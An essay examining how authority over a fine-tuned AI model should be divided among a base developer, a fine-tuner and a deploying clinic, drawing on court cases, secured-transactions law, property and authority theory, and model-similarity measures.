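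A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department couldn't rely on AI "trapped in amber".

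The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and thought it covered deliberate subversion and deception but not a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

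The judges were partly describing different kinds of control. As Judge Lin found, Anthropic can't access a copy that the Department already has. But a deployer that wants next year's model has to accept whatever habits the base developer has trained into it, which worried Katsas. A deployer therefore controls the copy it has but depends on its supplier for improvements.

The appeals court's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has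 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Department won the right to stop using Claude and to keep its contractors from using it in the Department's work. Neither court held that a deployer may use a model for every lawful purpose regardless of the supplier's terms. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, a court might have had to decide whether the government could take the model without the supplier's conditions. A clinic can also reject a supplier's terms and go elsewhere, but it can't label the supplier a national security risk. A buyer with that power may be able to make suppliers drop their conditions without establishing a right to do so.

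### Clinic C's staff-only rule

The model should have followed C's rule. Of the three, it was the best for C's consulting room, because it gave the nurses their assistant and was meant to keep patients away from it. The rule also narrowed what the model would do, so neither supplier had much reason to object.

C would have a weaker claim if it went beyond what its suppliers allowed. Suppose B had trained the model only on doses for adults, and its contract with C ruled out use with children. C may know its young patients far better than B does, but B knows what its training examples covered. C could ask B for a children's version or look for another supplier. It could also ignore the contract, since B can't see what happens on C's computers, but it would have no right to direct the model that way.

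If B sold C a finished, high-risk dosing assistant, B probably remains the provider under Article 25. C could become the provider by putting its own name on the assistant or by deliberately opening it to patients. CERRE treats a comparable change, extending a hiring tool to all of a company's job roles, as a doubtful case. Opening a dosing assistant to patients seems a bigger step, because a patient is much less likely than a nurse to spot a wrong dose.

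C's knowledge of the setting also counts against it, regardless of any damages a court might award. C knew that patients were sometimes alone with the terminal, but it relied on a written instruction that the model might not follow. A password would have kept the patient out whether or not the model followed the instruction.

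## The case for dividing authority among the parties

Each party has a good claim to direct part of the clinic model's behaviour. Firm A can insist on the conditions it published with its weights, Firm B decided that the model should discuss doses, and Clinic C knows who should be asking about them. So perhaps no party needs authority over all of the model's behaviour. Each could direct the part that it controls and understands, and be responsible for it.

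The main argument for dividing authority is that any single party would have to make decisions about things it can't see. Reed and colleagues argue that no one in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system, so a regulator that puts the whole burden on one company makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a base developer can't predict every change others will make to its model, and that a fine-tuner may weaken a safeguard without noticing, because even training on harmless, commonly used data can do that. With sole authority, A would be writing rules for a consulting room it has never heard of, and C would be ruling on training data it has never seen.

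### Eggs, flour and cakes

Property law already divides some mixtures, such as two farmers' grain. Section 9-336 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for the American states to enact, does something similar for lenders. It covers "commingled goods", which lose their identity when they are united with other goods in a product or mass. Examples are flour in a cake and ball bearings in a bin of identical ones.

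The section deals with security interests. A security interest is a lender's right to be paid out of particular goods if the borrower defaults. Suppose a baker has borrowed from one lender against eggs worth $300 and from another against flour worth $500, and uses both to make cakes worth $1,000. Neither lender can now recover its ingredient, so both claims move to the cakes. The official comment, which appears in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, divides the cakes' value in proportion to what each ingredient was worth when the baker mixed them. If ingredient $i$ was worth $v_i$ and the cakes are worth $V$, lender $i$'s share is

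$$s_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}\,V.$$

The egg lender's share is three eighths, or $375, and the flour lender's is $625.

No lender may collect more than its debt, according to the comment in the Maine Legislature's text. The baker owes the flour lender only $600, so the last $25 should presumably go to the egg lender, whose debt is $400. If the cakes were worth $600, the egg lender would get $225, the flour lender would get $375, and the baker would get nothing.

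Fagan takes his definition of mixed goods from this section, but he reads the law as giving the product to whoever supplied the more valuable input. In Minnesota's version of the section, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2017* (2017), the lenders instead "rank equally in proportion to the value of the collateral", so the egg lender keeps its claim even though the flour was worth more. In fairness to Fagan, the section divides money between creditors and doesn't decide who owns the cakes.

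### Why a share is not a rank

Suppose a court found that A had contributed 60 per cent of the value of the clinic's model, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. The court could easily divide money in those proportions, but not the model's answer to a nurse who asks about a dose. If A wants the model to refuse and the others want it to answer, no single response can give each party its share. The model could refuse at random 60 per cent of the time, but then nobody could rely on it.

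The parties could vote according to their shares, but A would then win every vote. If the shares were 45, 35 and 20 per cent, any two parties could outvote the third, and C would have as much power as A despite contributing less than half as much.

Value is also the wrong basis for dividing authority. A may have spent far more than the others, but that doesn't help it tell a patient from a nurse. In the cake example, lending ingredients gives no one authority over the baker either, since the flour lender can't order the baker to make bread instead.

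Section 9-336 does rank the lenders in one situation, regardless of value. If the egg lender has "perfected" its security interest, usually by filing a public notice, and the flour lender hasn't, the egg lender's claim comes first, as another example in the Maine Legislature's text shows. Public notice matters for AI models too, because a fine-tuner can take account of a condition it has read but not of a wish the base developer never disclosed.

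If several parties share authority over a model, dividing that authority by subject makes more sense than dividing it by percentage. For example, one party would decide who may use the model, and another would decide what it says about doses.

### Three ways to divide the work

Three recent proposals take a similar approach. They are mainly about accountability, not about which instruction should take priority, but a party can hardly be accountable for something it doesn't control.

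*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) combines findings from 122 studies into a Layered Accountability Architecture Framework. The base developer and the fine-tuner answer for the bottom layer, which covers the model and its origins. The application's developer and the deployer answer for the software around the model, such as its filters and the documents it searches. The next layer is human review, which the deployer organises and a qualified professional carries out. The deployer alone answers for the top layer, which covers audits, incidents and redress.

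In one example, a clinician asks for a summary of a patient's blood-thinning drug options. The records in the bottom layer show which version of the model is answering. The surrounding software makes the model cite guidelines and hold back when it is unsure whether a drug is unsafe for the patient. A named clinician overrides one unsupported sentence and records why, and the deployer logs the change for later audits.

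The deployer can give orders in every layer except the bottom one, because the base developer is a separate company. There, the deployer can instead choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues say accountability most often breaks down at this boundary. In the clinic's case, A and B are in the same layer, so the framework doesn't settle their disagreement about doses. It also assumes that somebody reviews each answer before anyone acts on it, and nobody did that before the patient took the drug. Chaturvedi and colleagues present the framework as a synthesis of the literature and have not tested it in a working organisation.

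Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the base developer tests its own model in general use and whoever customises it tests the new version in its intended setting. They recommend comparing the two versions as a routine test, as well as to trace the source of a harmful answer. For example, if a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants discriminates against some of them, and the base model does the same, the base developer is responsible.

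To make these comparisons possible, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where base developers would deposit unmodified copies of their models, and a voluntary register where modifiers would describe their changes. To encourage deposits, they propose a new law that would let courts presume a base developer was at fault if it had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing evidence confidentially to a neutral third party.

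The repository would be most useful for hosted models, because anyone can already keep a copy of an open-weight one. But companies that host their models are probably the least willing to hand over the weights.

Williams and colleagues compare three options for governments. The first is to regulate fine-tuners directly, which would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification. But there are thousands of fine-tuners, and the costs would fall hardest on small ones. The second is to make base developers guard against harmful modifications. That would involve far fewer companies, but they can't foresee everything and might forbid useful changes to be safe. The third is to rely on guidance and existing liability law, which can deal with risks nobody thought to write into a rule, but only after someone is harmed.

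Under one proposal, governments would issue voluntary guidance to base developers and fine-tuners. Any rules for base developers would cover the risks of later modification, and governments would be ready to impose targeted duties on fine-tuners who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

| Proposal | Base developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered framework | Record the model's version and training data, and disclose serious risks | Record the retraining and any drift in behaviour | Set filters, give reviewers power to overrule the model, investigate incidents |
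| Federated compliance | Test the base model and deposit a copy | Repeat the tests on the new model, test it in context, register the changes | Test its own customisations and take reasonable care to prevent harm |
| Rules for base developers, with targeted rules for fine-tuners | Test likely modifications, vet customers, restrict risky changes, share information | If the risk warrants it, register, test, replace damaged safeguards, report incidents | No new duties if it uses the model as supplied |

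Several of the base developer's duties in the last row assume that it hosts the model. For instance, Williams and colleagues suggest that a rule could require the developer to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10 per cent of the original training compute, unless the developer carries out extra checks. A could have blocked such fine-tuning on its own servers, but not after releasing the weights.

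### Whether one owner would invest more

Fagan argues that an all-or-nothing rule protects investment better than a division. Suppose another $1 million of work on a model would add $1.5 million to its value. A company that keeps the whole gain will do the work, but one that has to hand over half won't, because it would get back only $750,000. Fagan concedes that a partial share might be enough to get a system built, but he thinks the benefits of full investment outweigh anything gained by dividing the property.

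But if B invests the $1 million and A takes the whole gain, B gets nothing back, so the rule protects only the investor it favours.

The parties can also divide authority without dividing the proceeds. B could keep everything clinics pay for its dosing assistant and still have to respect A's published ban on, say, helping to make weapons.

Fagan has a better point about the clarity of single ownership. If A and B each thought the other was in charge of children's doses, neither would pay to improve them. Hacker and Holweg also see an advantage in concentrating some duties, because one company can generally act at the source more cheaply than a thousand can act later. I find this convincing for safeguards that nearly every user needs, but A can't write a suitable dosing rule for every clinic in the world.

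### The problem of many hands

When several parties share a duty, each may leave it to the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

Suppose three companies each check the model's doses independently and catch 90 per cent of the errors. Only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if each company relaxes because it knows the others are checking, and catches only 40 per cent, then $0.6^3$, or about 22 per cent, of the errors get through, compared with 10 per cent for one careful company alone.

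Reed and colleagues point out that even careful companies can cause a harm for which none of them is fully morally responsible. B might reasonably have expected a nurse to question a strange dose, and C might reasonably have expected the model to follow its staff-only instruction, but the patient could rely on neither safeguard.

Chaturvedi and colleagues want every override, change of settings and sign-off to be traceable to a named individual. This would help, but companies don't always manage it even internally. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which found that many online services had not clearly stated who was responsible for assessing their risks. And if each person is responsible for one part of a system, it may still be nobody's job to check how the parts work together.

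Reed and colleagues have a more promising answer. They would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold its suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That organisation then couldn't excuse itself by blaming its suppliers, and it would have a reason to demand information from them.

Something similar has worked in British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource their IT to make sure suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. But a clinic has less bargaining power than a bank, and Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about AI agents that behave unpredictably. They suggest regulators could strengthen users' position by publishing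 guidance on what information to ask for.

### A division for the clinic

A workable division would give each party the decisions it is best placed to make. A would set the limits published with its weights and be responsible for general knowledge and habits that B hadn't changed. B would decide how the model handles dosing questions and be responsible for the doses, including any inherited errors it could have found by testing. B would also have to check that the model still followed system prompts after retraining. C would decide who may use the model, where and for what, and would be responsible for passwords, supervision and switching the model off.

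This settles the original conflict. A's refusal to discuss doses was only a trained habit, and A's licence let B remove it, so B's rule applies when a nurse asks about a dose. When a patient asks, the question is who may use the model, so C's rule applies and the model should refuse. C would also be primarily responsible for making these arrangements work together in the consulting room.

But suppose B has trained the model to ask about a patient's kidney function before giving any dose, because the kidneys clear many drugs. C's system prompt tells the model to answer emergency room staff immediately, without asking questions. A nurse asks for a dose, and nobody has the patient's test results yet.

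B can say that this question is about how to calculate a dose, and C can say that it is about how its staff work in an emergency. Both are right, and each knows something important that the other doesn't. Joint testing could show how much less accurate the model is without the kidney results, but not whether the time saved is worth the extra errors. A rule favoring the more cautious instruction wouldn't help much either, because a late dose and a wrong dose can both kill a patient.

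B and C could agree in their contract which of them decides questions that fall within both their areas of authority. The party they chose would have the final say on some of the most dangerous questions the model faces.

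## The case against deriving authority from ownership

B and C can agree by contract which of them decides whether the model asks about a patient's kidneys in an emergency. But the patient whose dose depends on that decision didn't sign the contract, and neither did the nurse. B's ownership of the model gives them little reason to accept B's decision, because ownership explains why B may sell the model but not why anyone should accept B's rules for it.

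In its strongest form, the objection is that authority requires a reason beyond ownership, and no property doctrine can supply one. A man who owns a pair of scissors may use or sell them, but he needs a further reason before he may cut his neighbour's hair. Accession and specification only determine who owns the scissors. A court could therefore correctly identify the owner of every model without establishing who has legitimate authority over any of them.

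### Property as power over other people

Lawyers have traditionally distinguished ownership from government. The Romans called an individual's rule over things *dominium* and a prince's rule over people *imperium*. The American philosopher Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, argued that owners have both, writing that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". A property right holds between people because it is essentially a right to exclude others. If one family owns all the farmland in a valley, its neighbours must do what it wants or go hungry.

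Owners can have this power without giving orders. Cohen observed that manufacturers largely limit what clothes people can wear. Similarly, people who never change a base developer's defaults, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, get the tone and degree of caution the developer chose.

Cohen didn't conclude that private property was wrong. He thought people would always need some form of government, and was willing to consider government by businessmen. But he wanted owners to justify their power as any government should, and to accept duties with it. He regarded a city tenement owner as in effect a public official, who must light the halls and provide fire escapes.

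He also doubted that anyone could divide a product's value among the people who helped make it. The carpenter, the lumberman, the transport worker and the policeman who kept the peace while they worked all contribute to a table. Everyone whose writing the base developer used in training likewise contributed to the model, and comparing A's spending with B's leaves them out.

Cohen's argument is weaker where people can easily go elsewhere. A farmer who owns one field among many can't command much service from the neighbours. A has much less of this power than a company with a hosted model and no serious rivals, because A can't keep anyone away from weights they have already downloaded.

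Some property theorists also think Cohen conflated property with sovereignty. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees that both are forms of government, but argues that the relationship between them varies with the people an owner is dealing with, such as strangers or neighbours. Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty*, accepts that owners get to tell others what to do, but only within the scope of their ownership. That seems right, and it means ownership settles little here. The clinic may tell a patient to keep off its terminal, but the dose she should take is outside the scope of anyone's ownership.

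### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that doesn't mention ownership, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the normal justification thesis. Under this test, one person has authority over another if the other is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by deciding for herself. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, and a tax authority can work out what each share is. Its directives should rest on those same reasons. They then replace the taxpayer's own calculation, since she would gain little from the authority if she reconsidered its every decision.

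Under this test, someone can have authority over one person but not another, or on one subject but not another. Raz also made an exception for decisions that are more important to make yourself than to make well. A friend might choose a better present for your mother than you would, but you should probably still choose it yourself.

Raz wrote about people who receive orders. For a model, the equivalent question is whether nurses, patients and other companies have reason to accept the rules a party sets for it.

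A does well on dangers that few users can judge, such as which chemistry questions could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. A does badly with nurses who ask about doses, because a refusal is less useful to them than a reference book. But a patient alone at the terminal may well be better off with a refusal than with an answer she can't check. The same rule could therefore be legitimate for the patient but not for the nurse, and no ruling about who owns the weights could produce that result.

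B's claim depends on evidence. Suppose that in 1,000 emergency requests, ten patients come to serious harm if the model always asks about their kidneys first, sixteen if it always answers immediately, and twelve if each nurse decides. Nurses would then have reason to accept B's rule over both C's and their own judgement. They might still recognise a few cases, such as a cardiac arrest, where waiting is obviously worse. Raz thought people should make exceptions in such clear cases and otherwise follow the rule. Finding the real figures would require patients' records, which C is more likely to have than B.

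C's claim to authority is strongest where staff have to act together. Raz considered the ability to coordinate people a major, perhaps the main, source of a political authority's legitimacy. If nurses on different wards record the model's doses in different ways, a patient may get the same drug twice. One rule for the whole clinic prevents that, even if another rule would have been slightly better.

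Suppose B goes bankrupt and an investment fund buys the model. The fund then owns it, but if nobody there knows anything about kidneys, the nurses have no reason to defer to the fund about doses.

Expertise may not be enough either. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would make more money by doing whatever her financial adviser recommends. She would be wise to listen, but she doesn't owe the adviser obedience. One could reply that she should make decisions about her own money herself. That reply helps B less, since a nurse's decision about a dose is not a private matter.

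Thomas Christiano gives a more disturbing example in which the Nazis ask their opponent George to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. Following their orders is the best way for him to act on his own reasons, so the Nazis seem to pass Raz's test, yet it would be perverse to say that they have authority over him. Nathan Adams would therefore also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving directives. With those additions, the test is a much better guide than ownership for deciding whose rules people should accept.

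### One object and two claimants

Accession decides who owns a single object when two people have a claim to it. If a builder uses your beams in his house, you can't both have them, so a judge has to choose. But when company B retrains a copy of company A's model, A still has the original, so each company can direct its own version.

Copying also weakens the usual reason for compensating the party that loses the ownership dispute. A Roman painter who used someone else's board had to pay for it because the owner no longer had it. A still has the original after B copies it, so A would have to point to some other loss, such as sales to clinics that would have bought from A if B hadn't existed.

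The doctrines also leave out everyone except the two claimants. Cooley had to decide whether Wetherbee or the landowners should have the hoops, and he had no reason to consult people who might buy the barrels. The clinic's model, however, affects what drugs people take. The patient has at least as much at stake as any of the companies, but none of the five tests covers her interests.

A company can write a ranking that does include such people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from others whose interests it should consider. For example, if Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order because of their roles, responsibility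 and accountability, though users keep some protections that a business can't override.

Anthropic justifies having the most authority over Claude by saying that it trains Claude and is ultimately responsible for it, not that it owns Claude. This is a better reason to offer a user than ownership, though Anthropic was judging its own claim to authority.

### What vendors keep by contract

Companies can also gain control over what a model learns without claiming to own it. McCabe (2026), a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology deals, argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that AI vendors routinely do this in their contracts with customers.

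Like Henderson and Lemley, McCabe thinks copyright's exclusion of methods applies to weights. He traces the exclusion to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about bookkeeping gave no exclusive right to the system it described. He thinks lawmakers deliberately left useful methods free so that competitors could build on them.

Vendors get exclusive control by combining several ordinary contract terms. They sell access to a service, so customers never receive the model. Customers own only the "output", such as the text the model returns. The vendor keeps every right the contract doesn't mention and any improvement to the service, even one that came from a customer's corrections. Customers also can't use outputs to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about licences concerned people who download the weights, but these terms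 bind customers who never see them.

In the main example in *Shadow Derivatives*, a bank licenses a fraud-detection system. The vendor fine-tunes it on the bank's transactions and fraud reports, and it raises fewer false alarms. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved model to the bank's competitors. The bank helped improve the model, but has to start again if it changes supplier.

McCabe would have courts ask three questions before enforcing such terms. Does the contract give one side exclusive control over learning that copyright law doesn't restrict? Could the customer see what it was giving up and put a reasonable value on it? Would enforcement recreate rights that copyright law deliberately withholds? He doesn't want judges to strike down all of these contracts. They would enforce some, and might read others narrowly or require clearer disclosure.

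Vendors can reply that customers get a better service in return and can switch to another supplier. McCabe answers that a vendor can withdraw the service and still keep what the model has learned, and that customers can't switch freely because starting again is difficult. His argument matters less where a vendor doesn't train on its customers' data.

If C had used a hosted version of B's model, its nurses' corrections might have improved the doses at every other clinic that used the model. Patients would want that. But under terms like these, B alone would decide whether to pass the corrections on, and C would have agreed to this without knowing what its corrections were worth. C's consent therefore only weakly justifies B's control, even though consent looked like the most promising of the property tests.

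### Laws and public participation

If private ownership and contracts can't justify a model's rules, perhaps the public should make them. A legislature could decide which clinics may use a dosing assistant and what tests it must pass first. Because patients can vote against the people who made the law, they have a reason to accept it, and B can't offer them that reason. Cohen favoured public limits on owners, but he guessed that voters often chose officials for their speeches and likeable manners, and that bureaucrats cared too much for uniform procedure. He thought the choice between public and private control should depend on which organisation could do the particular job best.

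*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good behaviour alone can't make a company's rules legitimate. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, yet many of those people came to resent the companies' power over speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, may make those decisions fairer, but it doesn't justify Meta's power to make them. Abiri proposes that recognised public institutions should set important rules for AI, give reasons that ordinary people can understand, and let people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. An earlier essay, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), proposes AI constitutions made by the public, and AI courts.

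Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people widely believe a power is rightful. They could be wrong, so the belief's popularity alone wouldn't show that they had good reason to accept the power. The proposals also need a particular public, and A's model may be running in dozens of countries. Copying the model helps, because each country can make rules for the copies used on its own territory.

A company can also consult the public directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules and agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time on average. Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking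 rules.

This is useful evidence about what people want. But OpenAI chose the prompts, participants had to read English, and nobody asked them to approve the final changes. OpenAI acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. Even complete agreement would have shown only that people liked the rules, and someone can like a rule while objecting to the company's right to make it.

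*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the reasons for letting affected people choose a model's values instead of leaving the choice to experts. One is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time when each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. Most people would be guessing about a drug dose, so the theorem gives no reason to put doses to a vote. It doesn't help much with disputed values either, because it assumes that there is a correct answer.

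A better reason for public participation is that people disagree about values and nobody can prove their own view correct. Giving everyone a fair say might then justify a rule that nobody can prove is right. Steingrüber and Baum see difficulties with this too. Somebody has to choose the voting procedure before anyone can vote, and the few rules that everyone accepts may be too weak to control a model.

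They also think that coercion is usually a more pressing worry than authority. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat hasn't ordered its user to become a vegetarian. Whoever set its rules has coerced her only if she can't easily buy meat some other way. A government could therefore protect people by making sure they can choose among models with different values. This works well for C, which can change its supplier, but does much less for a patient, who has to accept whichever model her clinic has bought.

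*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* ends by suggesting combining expert judgement with public input. For the clinic, a public body might decide how much risk from a dosing assistant is acceptable, and pharmacists could then test whether B's model meets that standard.

### Property tests as defaults

A defender of the old doctrines can concede nearly all of this and still want to use them. Nurses can't wait for a public consultation, and companies need to know whose rules apply before they invest. The doctrines could serve as a starting point even if they don't justify anyone's authority.

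Cohen himself offers some support for this. He thought the law should protect possession until somebody shows a better claim, because people plan around what they have and constant challenges would make everyone insecure. Applied to models, his principle would leave C in charge of its own copy unless someone had a good reason to object.

This works well for disputes in which only the companies have much at stake, such as whether B may sell its model under its own name. It also helps to know who can repair a model or switch it off while a dispute continues. But the tests don't always produce a clear default. A made nearly all of the clinic's model if contributions are measured by computation, but B did if they are measured by market value. A judge would need some idea of what the default was for to choose between those measures, and the doctrines were supposed to let everyone postpone that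 question.

The bigger difficulty is who gets to challenge the default. In a property lawsuit, the challenger is normally someone else who claims the property. The patient doesn't want to own the model, and she may be able to sue over her injury, but only after she has taken the wrong dose. If C's control of its copy is to be only a default, patients and nurses need someone outside the clinic, such as a health regulator, who can hear their objections and order C to change its rules.

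## Whether a fine-tuned model is a new thing

A health regulator who heard a nurse's complaint about the clinic's model would want to know what Firm B's retraining had changed, and so would a judge who used the old property tests as a default. B's claim is stronger if its model is a new kind of thing and nobody could sensibly turn it back into Firm A's. A retrained language model resembles the original far more than wine resembles grapes. It usually has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and it may answer most questions in much the same way. Researchers can measure how much its behaviour has changed and how hard the change is to reverse.

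### Comparing what two models can do

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Their paper, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, concludes that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Somebody has to set a threshold, which the paper treats as a matter of policy and law. It mentions the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Similarly, engineers can change how a computer stores and runs a model without changing its answers.

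They do explain how to measure the change that a threshold would apply to. Their preferred method compares the two models' capability profiles, which record how difficult a task each model can manage in several broad areas. Suppose retraining changes a model's levels in four areas from 3, 4, 2 and 3 to 3, 4, 4 and 2. The third level has risen by 2 and the fourth has fallen by 1, so the total change is 3.

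When several firms retrain a model in turn, adding up the changes lets a regulator see that the model has changed a lot, even if each firm changed it only a little. If one firm raises an ability by 1 level and the next by 2, the total is 3. But the total is too low if one firm undoes another's work.

A profile can miss a great deal, though, because two models can be equally good at something and still give different answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also describe a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It compares the models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and allows for the agreement one would expect anyway:

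$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the simplest version, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the share on which two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the models are right with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each question has $k$ options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

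A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show.

Suppose A's model and B's each answer 80 out of 100 medical questions correctly, with four options per question. Unrelated models with these scores would choose the same option on about 65 questions, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + (0.2 \times 0.2)/3 \approx 0.653$. If A's and B's models choose the same option on 90 questions, CAPA is $(0.90 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or about 0.71. If they do so on only 70, CAPA is about 0.13, because they agree only slightly more often than unrelated models would, even though their scores haven't changed.

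The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option. This is more informative, but if a model spreads its probability across several options, an exact copy of it can score well below 1. A regulator would therefore need to compare the original with itself before choosing a threshold.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. That makes sense for the Act, but it works poorly for the clinic. B mainly changed what the model would discuss, and such tendencies can change while a model's abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding tendencies to the profile, but leave the details to later work.

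CAPA could miss B's change too. The recommended method counts only the probability that a model places on the listed options, which would leave out a refusal. Leaving out refusals might help someone investigating the wrong dose. A's model refuses to state doses, but an investigator with the weights could give it four doses to choose from and see which one it assigns the highest probability. If that is the same wrong dose that B's model gives, the error probably came from A's pretraining.

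Testing every derived model is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider judging by features of the retraining, such as its cost, the computation, the amount of data, or how many weights changed. The European Commission's one-third rule uses this kind of shortcut. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn against assuming, without experiments on each common method, that such figures predict changes in behaviour. Removing a skill from a model, for instance, is much easier than adding one, so equal effort can produce very different changes.

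None of this shows that either A or B is right in general. Whether B's model is new depends on which behaviour someone counts. Hume thought similarly that what counts as the greater part of a joint product depends on which quality one considers.

### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1

The two methods would probably give different results for Perplexity's *R1 1776*. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made the model in 2025 by retraining DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model trained to reason through problems. eWeek reported that the original either refused to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors or gave pro-China answers. This made it less useful even for people with no special interest in politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to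 Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, in several languages. Human raters and AI judges assessed how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also found that the retrained model did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

R1 1776 would count as essentially the same model as DeepSeek-R1 if we compared their capabilities, but as a different one if we compared their answers about Taiwan. The second description seems better for anyone who wants to ask about Taiwan, and it supports Perplexity's claim to decide how the model handles such subjects. DeepSeek can still reply that it created nearly all of the model's skill.

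Perplexity chose the questions and ran the tests itself, and the tests measured evasion. A model can answer frankly and still be wrong or biased in another direction, so the results don't establish Perplexity's claim that the model is "unbiased". Others have since modified R1 1776, as Perplexity modified DeepSeek's model. Hugging Face lists 11 further fine-tunes, whose makers may have removed whatever they disliked about it.

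### Adapters and full retraining

Justinian would have asked whether anyone could turn the derived model back into the original. This is very easy for one common kind of fine-tuning.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. In full retraining, the fine-tuner may alter every number in every grid. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the fine-tuner freezes each original grid $W$ and trains two thin ones, $U$ and $V$, whose product the software adds to it:

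$$W' = W + UV.$$

Take a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-8 adapter, $U$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $V$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold

$$2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$$

numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many as the original grid. Multiplying them produces a full-sized grid, so this small file can shift all 16.8 million weights at once, though only in a limited set of patterns.

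If B keeps its adapter as a separate file, anyone can recover A's model exactly by not loading it. Removing the adapter is then much easier than recovering gold from a bowl, so the reversibility test favours A. If B merges the adapter into the weights and distributes only the result, nobody can undo the merge without a copy of the adapter or the original model. The same is true after full retraining, except that the difference between the two models is then as large as the model itself.

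But A published its original, so C can download it again however thoroughly B retrained its own copy. If that counts as reversal, A wins the test against everyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model. If the test instead requires recovering the original from B's file alone, B can win by merging its adapter into the weights. Authority over the model would then depend on how B saved the file, which would be strange.

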